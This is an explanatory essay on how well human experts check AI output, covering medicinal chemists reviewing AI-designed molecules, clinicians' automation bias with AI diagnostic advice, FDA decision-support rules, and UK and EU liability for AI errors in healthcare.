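The drug company Pharmacia tested its chemists' consistency in 2002, when it was deciding which compounds to buy for its collection. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes how 13 chemists reviewed about 22,000 compounds in 11 lists and removed any they considered undesirable. The researchers had secretly added to every list the same 250 compounds, which a very experienced senior chemist had already rejected. The chemists were not very consistent in which compounds they rejected.

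The study's design resembles a seeded-error study of treatment plans, but the 250 planted "errors" were errors only in one person's opinion, so a chemist who kept one may have been right. The chemists' inconsistency still matters to a company, because removing a compound from a list effectively removes similar ones from consideration too.

Kutchukian and colleagues asked 19 chemists to go through eight batches of 500 fragments (small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs) and select the ones they would be willing to develop. One chemist accepted 7% of the fragments and another 97%. Differences in strategy explain part of this range. Chemists who said they picked only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, while those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%.

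At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, mostly on rejecting them. If every chemist had accepted fragments at random at the group's average rate of 45%, they would still have agreed this much on about 3% of fragments, nearly always on rejecting them. The chemists weren't very consistent with themselves either. On a scale from 0 (entirely different choices) to 1 (identical), their choices scored an average of 0.52 against their own earlier ones and 0.28 against each other's.

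The chemists also seemed to use fewer criteria than they reported. Each reported about eight, but statistical models could predict most chemists' choices fairly well from one or two. For one chemist, the best predictor was fragment size, which that chemist hadn't mentioned. The models weren't perfect, so they may have missed criteria that mattered for only a few fragments. Using few criteria can be reasonable, since simple rules sometimes predict better than complicated ones. But the mismatch is a problem for accountability, because a chemist who has to explain a decision later may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with it.

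### Teaching software what chemists like

Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried to get more consistent answers by asking an easier question. They showed 35 chemists at Novartis two molecules at a time and asked which one they would follow up in an early search for a drug. They kept the question vague to capture gut feeling. The chemists gave more than 5,000 answers in all.

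In two preliminary rounds, nine and 14 chemists picked one molecule from each pair they saw. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.40 and 0.32 between chemists in the two rounds, and about 0.6 between a chemist's first and repeat choices on the same pair. If both choices are equally popular, a kappa of 0.40 means that two chemists pick the same molecule in about 70% of pairs.

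The researchers then trained a model to give every molecule a score, much as chess ratings do for players:

probability that a chemist prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The model predicts a 50% chance of each choice if the scores are equal, and an 88% chance that the chemist will prefer A if A is two points ahead. After 5,000 answers, the model scored 0.74 at predicting preferences, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

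The study provides little evidence about whether chemists notice toxic groups. After the first round, the chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules had obvious problems, so the researchers used automatic filters to remove such structures, and from then on the chemists compared only molecules that had passed the filters.

According to Choung and colleagues, project teams at Novartis now use the score to filter molecules without anyone examining them. Software can therefore reject a molecule because it predicts that a chemist wouldn't like it. When the researchers let a design program push the score beyond the range in their data, it produced some odd and even invalid molecules.

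### Agreement doesn't show who is right

None of these three studies measured how often chemists catch errors, because none compared their choices with a correct answer. But the rate at which chemists agree limits how accurate they can be on average. Suppose one molecule in each pair is better, and two chemists agree on 70% of pairs. In the other 30%, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy is at most 85%, and could be as low as 15% if they are wrong every time they agree.

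To learn how many good molecules chemists reject, researchers would have to make and test the rejects as well as the chosen molecules. Suppose software proposes 1,000 molecules, 20 of which would work, and a chemist keeps 100, including five of the 20. The chemist has helped, because 5% of the chosen molecules work, compared with 2% of the whole list. But the company never learns about the 15 good molecules it threw away. Making and testing 100 of the rejects would be expensive and would probably find only one or two of them.

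As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study of AI-generated molecules from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work compares software with chemists' opinions. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, a test of large language models, includes 1,000 of the molecule pairs from Choung and colleagues and checks whether the models pick the same molecules as the chemists did. A model could score well by reproducing the chemists' biases along with their knowledge.

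### The molecule that looked like a known drug

The best-known dispute over an AI-designed molecule was about whether it was new. Zhavoronkov and colleagues (2019), most of them at the company Insilico Medicine, described software that designed molecules to block DDR1, an enzyme involved in scarring. They trained it on known DDR1 blockers and other data, and its scoring system favored new molecules.

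The model produced 30,000 structures. Automatic filters removed those with reactive or suspicious groups, further steps narrowed the list, and the team picked 40 at random to represent what was left. A patent check suggested that 39 of the 40 were outside existing patents. The team then chose six that looked easy to make, and had all six made by day 35 of the project and tested by day 46.

Two of the six molecules blocked DDR1 strongly, two blocked it less strongly, and two were inactive. In mice, the best of them, compound 1, stayed in the blood long enough to be promising.

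Pat Walters and Mark Murcko published a critique in the same journal, *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry* (2020). One criticism was that compound 1 closely resembled ponatinib, a leukaemia drug already on the market. In an online notebook, *Dissecting the Hype With Cheminformatics*, Walters shows how to check this by comparing compound 1 with about 3,000 drugs in two ways. Ponatinib was the closest match both times, and the slower comparison took a minute and a half on a laptop. Ponatinib was already known to block DDR1 at 9 nanomolar, close to compound 1's 10 nanomolar, so Walters concludes that compound 1's performance was "not particularly surprising".

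To explain how compound 1 worked, the 2019 paper fitted it by computer into a published structure of DDR1. According to e-Drug3D's database entry *Ponatinib*, that structure shows DDR1 with ponatinib attached, which makes the resemblance easier to understand.

Zhavoronkov and his co-author Alán Aspuru-Guzik published *Reply to 'Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry'* in 2020. About three years after the original paper, the developers returned to the dispute in *From Paper to Industrial-scale Platform*. They say a team with a small budget picks the molecules that are cheapest to make. They accept that compound 1 may have been similar to ponatinib, but say it was still new and therefore patentable. They also concede that a single design model can't yet take a drug all the way to human trials.

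Both sides had commercial interests. Walters worked for Relay Therapeutics, a company that also designs drugs with computers, and Murcko sat on its board. But anyone can repeat the comparison with ponatinib, and the developers don't deny the resemblance. The two sides were really using "new" in different senses. A molecule can be absent from every patent and still be a small variation on a drug that chemists know well. (A patent also requires that the invention wasn't obvious, so being new isn't enough by itself.)

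The critics made compound 1's success weaker evidence of what the software could do, since a close relative of a known DDR1 blocker has a good chance of blocking DDR1. They didn't show that the compound failed. They also gave anyone developing it a reason to look for ponatinib's other effects, because ponatinib acts on many enzymes similar to DDR1. The original team had tested compound 1 against 44 of these enzymes and found it fairly selective. But no enzyme test would have revealed the resemblance to ponatinib, which could be found only by someone who knew the existing drugs or thought to search a database.

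### Tests that don't depend on the reviewer

The two inactive molecules, by contrast, had passed the automatic filters and the team's selection, and nothing in their drawn structures had suggested they would be inactive. The enzyme test revealed this within days. Compound 1 was at least 1,000 times as potent as either of them, and that result didn't depend on who had chosen the molecules or how confident they were.

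Drug design can rely less on a reviewer's judgment mainly because a proposed molecule must be made and then tested on enzymes, cells, animals and people, and most of these steps can reveal a different problem.

People still decide which tests to run and what the results mean. Some molecules appear to work only because they interfere with the test, and others act on almost everything. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* warns that many published discoveries are probably molecules of these two kinds, and recommends involving chemists early to identify and remove them. A test therefore protects against a reviewer's mistake only if it is well designed.

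### What the rentosertib trial established

Rentosertib shows how much a company can learn from these tests, and how slowly. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the developers' own paper, reports that the drug reduced scarring in animals and that 78 healthy people took part in a first safety trial.

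The next trial, a phase 2a study in China, enrolled 71 patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The main aim was to test whether patients could take the drug safely. The review calls the drug safe and well tolerated, with rare side effects that included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

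The result that attracted most attention was the change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. Another review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, notes that this rise exceeds the roughly 80 mL that doctors consider meaningful. But the group was small, so the average rise could still be partly due to chance.

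Each group had only about 18 patients. If changes in individual patients had a standard deviation of 180 mL, an illustrative figure, the 95% confidence interval for the 119 mL difference between the two groups would run from about zero to about 240 mL. The trial also tested three doses, and the best of several results tends to look better than it is. Under the same assumption, the best of three ineffective doses would still appear to add an average of 36 mL. The 60 mg group is a natural place to look for a benefit, though, because it took the largest single dose.

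Small groups limit the safety findings too. If none of 18 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 15%. And 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug keeps working or helps people live longer.

| Test of rentosertib | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Less scarring | Whether people would respond |
| Phase 1, 78 healthy people | Acceptable short-term safety | Any effect on the disease |
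| Phase 2a, 71 patients | Tolerable for 12 weeks, with signs of better lung function | Whether the benefit is real and lasting, and rarer harms |

A similar trial planned in the United States would add only 60 patients. No larger trial appears to have reported results as of early October 2026, so it's too early to say that rentosertib works. If it fails, the company will have to work out whether the AI chose the wrong target or designed the wrong molecule, since the trials test both at once.

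### When the first full test is the patient

Treatment plans and image readings have no comparable series of tests. Physicists can fire a planned beam at a measuring device, but that shows only whether the machine delivers the plan correctly, not whether the contour is in the right place. A biopsy could check a mammogram that a radiologist has called normal, but nobody would do a biopsy without a reason to suspect cancer. In both cases, the first full test may be what happens to the patient, perhaps years later. Even then, a doctor may never be able to trace a recurrence to a few missing millimetres of contour.

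Time and money explain part of the difference. A company can spend years testing one molecule because it hopes to sell it to thousands of people, while a plan serves one patient who needs treatment within weeks. A more basic reason is that every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so a trial in other people is evidence about the tablet the next patient takes. But each contour is new, so somebody has to look at it even when results from 1,000 earlier patients show that the software is usually right.

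## When a clinician passes AI advice to a patient

Doctors rarely sign off on AI advice separately. A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or treatment, judges it and tells the patient, and it becomes the doctor's advice. Suppose a family doctor asks a language model how to treat a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and the model recommends a blood thinner at the standard dose. If the doctor repeats this, the woman hears it as the doctor's recommendation, and her record may show only a prescription. A radiotherapy department can compare an approved contour with the software's draft, but here nobody may have saved the model's answer.

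### What the doctor has to do

Doctors have to reach their own judgement, whatever the software recommends. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors, adopted a policy called *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this policy, doctors are responsible for decisions they make with AI and should be able to give a reason for following its advice. Following the advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the advice should document why.

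Requiring a note only when doctors disagree with the AI makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, the same problem that Sterz and colleagues saw with override reports. Notes would be more useful if doctors also wrote them when they agreed. A note such as "Standard dose, kidney function normal in March" takes a few seconds to type and shows that the doctor looked at something besides the recommendation.

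The UK's General Medical Council (GMC) relies mainly on its general standards. *Good medical practice* (2024) tells doctors to propose a treatment only if they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that it meets the patient's needs. They must also record their findings, what they told the patient and what they decided. *Decision making and consent* (2020) requires them to explain the options, including the risks and uncertainties of each. Neither document specifically requires a doctor to mention AI.

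Regulators and patients broadly supported this approach at a February 2026 workshop for the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the GMC and the other UK health regulators. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals*, report that many of the 38 participants wanted help applying existing standards to AI rather than new ethical principles. The professions that use AI had separate events instead, and the report presents its findings as a starting point for guidance.

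Smith and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a professional to confirm that a tool is approved for the task, follow its instructions, report errors and check its output for "face validity", meaning that it looks plausible. That last check is weak, because language models are good at producing plausible text. In one of the workshop's invented cases, an AI tool summarises a social worker's meeting with Kai and wrongly records that he has thought about suicide. The social worker scans the summary for a couple of minutes and pastes it into the record, which triggers an urgent mental health assessment. The false sentence would look plausible in many social work records. To catch it, the social worker would have had to remember the conversation or go back to the recording.

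Participants also worried that employers would fill the time AI saves with more patients. Smith and colleagues describe a "perfect storm" in which professionals are pushed to use AI, can't realistically challenge it and keep all the responsibility. They become "moral crumple zones", M. C. Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. One group at the workshop thought guidance could help by giving professionals something to show an employer when they ask for time to check the AI's output.

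### Whether to tell the patient

Workshop participants felt strongly that patients should know when AI is used in their care, but disagreed about consent. Some thought consent should be part of a shared decision. Others preferred to inform patients and give them a choice without asking for explicit consent every time, partly because AI may soon be involved in most care.

California and Texas differ on whether clinicians must tell patients about AI use even after reviewing the AI's output. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, and how to reach a person. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment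 recommendations to review the records it creates and to tell the patient they have used it.

In California, a professional's review takes the place of disclosure. That makes sense if the review is thorough, because the patient is getting the professional's own judgement and may not care which tools helped form it. But the law treats a quick glance the same as a thorough review, and the patient can't tell which one took place.

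Disclosure matters most when the doctor has no other evidence for the advice. In another of the workshop's cases, software marks a tumour on a CT scan where a radiographer sees nothing. The hospital's policy allows staff to follow the software, and the patient wants treatment. To weigh the side effects of treatment against the risk of waiting, the patient needs to know that only the software has found a tumour. Disclosure matters less for the woman with atrial fibrillation if her doctor has checked the guideline and would have prescribed the same drug anyway.

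A patient who is told about AI-assisted advice and consents to it still depends on the doctor to notice if it is wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which fluent explanations of wrong AI answers reduced accuracy by about 21%, apparently among people without medical training. The doctors in that research were not misled in this way, though medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

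### The US test of independent review

In the United States, the doctor's ability to check advice can also decide whether the software counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out the four conditions that software must meet to be excluded:

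1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations that support a health professional's judgement without replacing it.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

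Under the first condition, software that contours or reads scans is a device no matter how well a clinician can check it. FDA gives the example of software that makes a radiotherapy plan for a professional to review. When software gives written advice based on a patient's notes, the fourth condition often decides whether it is a device.

FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in tests. The professional should also see how the recommendation relates to the patient and whether any expected information was missing.

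Two of the FDA's examples show when a program counts as a device. One program, which is not a device, ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the oncologist the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and identifies those that best match the patient. Another ranks depression treatments using a similar database, but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. Because the doctor can't review the basis for its ranking, it is a device and stays under the agency's oversight.

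FDA thinks software for critical, urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the professional probably won't have time to review anything. It doesn't plan to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from details such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. But it would still regulate similar software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, as well as a program that warns a junior doctor in an emergency department that a patient may be having a heart attack.

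The FDA used to treat urgency as part of the third condition. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, moving it to the fourth left the overall approach unchanged, and the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The move makes sense because a reviewer needs time. But a family doctor with ten minutes per patient can't read three full study reports before the next appointment, even though the decision isn't time-critical in the FDA's sense.

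A more serious weakness is that the test covers only what the software is designed to make possible. FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can understand the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't set a share of wrong recommendations that users must catch. The same guidance does describe automation bias, including the risk that it grows when decisions are urgent.

The guidance also fits general language models poorly. It mentions AI in passing as one method a developer might have to describe, though Covington calls it silent on AI. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs has one purpose and a known set of studies behind it, but a developer can't describe in advance the evidence behind every answer a chatbot might give.

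### Biased predictions with and without a heat map

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing clinicians the basis of an AI prediction helps them catch errors. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was to be the cause.

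Clinicians diagnosed the first two cases without AI, to measure their usual accuracy. They diagnosed six more with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone, according to The Hospitalist. The table shows the share of diagnoses that clinicians got right, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

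| Predictions | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. They improved accuracy by about the same small amount with the standard model, so there's no sign that they were especially good at exposing errors.

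As in other seeded-error studies, no patient was at risk and errors were unusually common. Two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients, so better training might help. But an editorial published with the study warned that time pressure in real hospitals would probably make the problem worse.

A heat map would do so little because it shows which area of an image influenced the model, but not what the model concluded from that area. If a model overestimates pneumonia in older patients, its heat map might highlight the lower part of a lung, where pneumonia often appears, and a doctor would find the location reasonable. The doctor couldn't see how much the patient's age counted, and so couldn't check the model's reasoning against the facts.

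Other evidence on heat maps is mixed. In an experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. Heat maps looked more helpful in the Milan mammography experiment, though practice may explain part of that. A map may be more useful to someone who can judge the highlighted tissue for themselves, as a breast radiologist can.

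### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can explain its advice in words, which should give a doctor more to check. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all had 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

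Three reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

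These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The doctors would then have resisted or avoided the wrong advice more often than not, but still done far worse than colleagues who received good advice.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of this gap comes from bad advice making doctors less accurate and how much from good advice making them more accurate. If unaided doctors would have been right 75% of the time, for example, good advice would have added about 15 points and bad advice would have taken away about 13.

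A later trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light calculated from the ratings of three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

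The result is encouraging, but the doctors may simply have followed the traffic light. If so, they would be relying on four models instead of one, and an error that all four shared would show as green. The warnings also showed doctors where to look, which the model's own explanation doesn't do.

Showing more of a model's reasoning doesn't seem to have the same effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, saw a model's answer and tried again. Biased answers often left their diagnoses unchanged or made them worse. The doctors then saw the model's step-by-step reasoning and made a third attempt, but this didn't reduce the effect of the biased answers. The estimates were very imprecise, so a modest benefit is still possible. But reasoning that starts from the same mistake may just make it more convincing.

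### A basis that a doctor can check

A citation seems a better basis for judging AI advice than a heat map or a fluent argument, because the doctor can open the source and see whether it supports the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on medical questions, first alone and then with a model's answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors switched from a wrong answer to the right one 64% of the time when the model was right, and kept their own right answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong.

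A supporting citation made doctors more likely to follow the model's advice, whether or not it was right. They accepted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation, up from 34% without one, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model is right when it and the doctor disagree. The table applies the study's rates to 100 hypothetical disagreements in which either the doctor or the model is right.

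| Disagreements in which the model is right | Doctor's final answers right, with citation | Doctor's final answers right, without citation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 69 | 46 |
| 57 of 100 | 59 | 59 |
| 40 of 100 | 52 | 69 |

At these rates, citations help as long as the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements. A strong model may usually meet that threshold, so citations could be good for patients overall while making the model's remaining errors harder to catch. The researchers appear to have compared questions with and without supporting citations, rather than adding citations at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the effect. They also don't seem to have planted the errors.

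The argument behind the FDA's fourth condition is therefore only partly right. Seeing the basis for a recommendation gives doctors a chance to catch an error, but many will take the fact that a basis is provided as a reason not to check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Providing full study reports might satisfy the FDA even if doctors don't read them.

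For the woman with atrial fibrillation, a useful basis for the advice would be the guideline passage that sets the dose, shown next to her latest kidney results. Some blood thinners need a lower dose when the kidneys work poorly. The doctor would have to check that the guideline matches the model's output, and then that it applies to the patient. Both checks compare two things on the screen, which a heat map or a confidently worded paragraph doesn't allow. Physicists reviewing radiotherapy plans usually got such comparisons right.

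A good citation supports the advice the model gave but doesn't show what the model left out. For example, an overactive thyroid can cause atrial fibrillation, but the model might not mention it. Even if every guideline it cited were genuine, up to date and correctly applied, the doctor would still have to think of the thyroid test.

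## Who answers when a signed candidate was wrong

Suppose the woman with the persistent cough had a small lung cancer when her family doctor sent her for a chest X-ray. The hospital's AI tool marked nothing, and the radiologist signed a normal report. A year later, another doctor found that the cancer had spread. She could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the company that made the software, and would have to prove something different in each case.

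Courts have decided very few cases about AI errors. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of lawyers led by a senior judge, issued England's main guidance in July 2026. In this legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues apply existing law to harm from AI. The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

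### The claim against the radiologist

To win a negligence claim, the woman must show that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her harm. A radiologist owes that duty with or without AI, so the argument would be about the breach and the harm. Under the Bolam test, English courts judge a breach by whether a responsible body of professionals would have supported what the doctor did. Judges can still reject a professional opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis. In its commentary *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co, another law firm, expects the Bolam test to remain central.

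Missing a cancer isn't always negligent. If the shadow on the X-ray was obvious, the software's failure to flag it wouldn't excuse the radiologist. If it was so faint that careful radiologists often miss such shadows, a negligence claim would probably fail even if the hospital had no AI.

The case is harder when most radiologists would see a shadow on their own but many would miss it after the software had marked nothing. Taib and colleagues found this pattern with mammograms. The patient's lawyer would compare the radiologist with others reading unaided, while the defence would prefer to compare them with others using the same tool. The defence could then cite automation bias to argue that the mistake was normal. A judge might well reject that argument, but no English court appears to have ruled on it.

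According to Clyde & Co, a professional who doesn't understand an AI tool well enough will find it harder to show that they used reasonable skill and care. A radiologist could also be negligent for not using AI. Mills & Reeve give the UKJT's example of not using a tool that is highly effective at identifying tumours and could have been bought at reasonable cost.

Even if the radiologist was negligent, the woman must show that a correct report would probably have led to a better outcome, which is a serious obstacle in cases of late diagnosis. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived long-term even with prompt treatment. If prompt treatment had given the woman a 60% chance of a cure and she now has 20%, she can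 recover full compensation for the lost cure. If her chance fell from 45% to 5%, the same 40-point drop, she gets nothing for the lost chance of a cure. Some US states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

Lawyers would also want to know what the software showed at the time. Experts could rerun it on the X-ray, but only if the hospital had recorded which version it was using and the company had kept that version. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that courts may view a claimant's evidence more favorably when a defendant failed to keep records it should have kept. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to save the software's output as well as the signed report.

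### The claim against the hospital

In England, the woman would probably sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital. A trust is vicariously liable for its employees, which means it must compensate patients harmed by an employee's negligence at work. A state-backed scheme pays the compensation. But vicarious liability requires a negligent person, and software isn't a legal person, so the trust can't be vicariously liable for the software's mistake.

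The trust also owes its patients a duty of care that it can't pass on to a supplier. In the UKJT's example, a trust that uses a company's diagnostic tool can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. It can pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the developer under their contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

This duty requires only reasonable care, so it doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. If the trust, the radiologist and the developer were all careful, and the tool missed one of the few cancers that any such tool would miss, the woman might have no negligence claim against any of them.

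The trust might also be negligent in its own right if it bought the tool without testing it, trained nobody to use it or gave radiologists too little time to read each X-ray. If managers had cut that time from four minutes to two when the software arrived, the woman's lawyer could argue that the trust had made a missed cancer more likely, whatever the radiologist did.

England's care regulator, CQC, expects hospitals to manage these risks. Mills & Reeve's *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) describes CQC's May 2026 statement as the regulator's first formal one on AI. CQC warns that AI mistakes can be hard to spot, sometimes until after someone has been harmed, and that accountability and liability can be unclear. It expects providers to monitor the output continuously, train staff and have clear ways of dealing with harm. CQC doesn't approve individual AI tools,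 and its statement doesn't settle who should pay. It can take action against an unsafe hospital, but the woman would still have to bring her own claim for compensation.

Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up, agreed early on that uncertainty about liability was a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. In its final recommendations, as reported by HTN, the commission asks the health department to bring organisations together to ensure that patients have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. It leaves the difficult questions of who pays and what proof is required for later.

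*Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion by Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics, recommends a clearer rule that makes the institution liable by default. The institution could recover money from a clinician only for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and could also pursue the manufacturer. The patient wouldn't need to work out whether the software, the radiologist or the combination of the two was at fault.

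### The claim against the manufacturer

The woman could claim that the manufacturer was negligent. According to Mandagere, the UKJT suggests that a developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that its output was likely to contain errors, that radiologists would find them difficult to detect and that they would cause harm. Evidence that experienced readers overlook what the software misses could therefore help a patient sue the developer.

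Proving that a developer was careless is difficult, so a patient might prefer strict liability, which would require her to prove a defect but not carelessness. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but lawyers generally read it as covering physical goods. Clyde & Co think an X-ray machine with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot used by a clinician probably wouldn't. If the lung software runs on a remote server, the woman's claim could fail because the software may not count as a product, regardless of how well it reads X-rays.

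The law may change. In its *Product liability* project, the Law Commission provisionally proposes counting software and AI systems as products, however companies supply them. It also proposes letting courts presume a defect in some cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

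The EU has already made this change in its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, as Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime* notes. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and the old rules continue to cover earlier ones. It expressly includes software, whether run on a hospital computer or through the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

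Under the directive, the woman must still prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if she has a plausible case. They must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose that evidence, or if the software did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her harm, was likely.

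One missed cancer doesn't prove a defect. If the manufacturer accurately states that its software finds 90% of lung cancers, 10 of every 100 patients with the disease will get a wrong result even when the software performs as promised. The woman's case would be stronger if the software found only 70% at her hospital, because that would fall short of its stated performance. The three ethics councils want the definition of a defect to explicitly cover poor performance, which they acknowledge would significantly extend the directive.

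### The professional in between

A manufacturer could argue that its software only assisted in diagnosing the woman, because a radiologist looked at the same X-ray and signed the report.

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case that founded modern negligence law in Britain, Lord Atkin said that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care when there is no reasonable possibility of anyone examining the goods before they reach them. But a manufacturer of image-reading software expects someone to examine the software's readings, and its instructions usually require this.

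US courts have a related rule for drugs and medical devices, the learned intermediary doctrine. A manufacturer normally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a case about a woman's ruptured breast implant, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the manufacturer couldn't rely on the surgeon as an intermediary because it hadn't warned him adequately. Mandagere reports that the UKJT cites this case as an example of how liability can divide between a doctor and a supplier.

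For the lung software, a label requiring a radiologist to review every image would be a weak warning because it doesn't identify what the software tends to miss. A warning that the software often misses small tumours behind the heart would be more useful. Even then, the doctrine mainly concerns warnings, so it wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim that the design was defective.

The EU directive limits this argument further. If a defect and someone else's mistake together caused the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same. The woman could claim all her compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. The radiologist's signature would affect how the defendants split the cost, but wouldn't by itself reduce what she receives.

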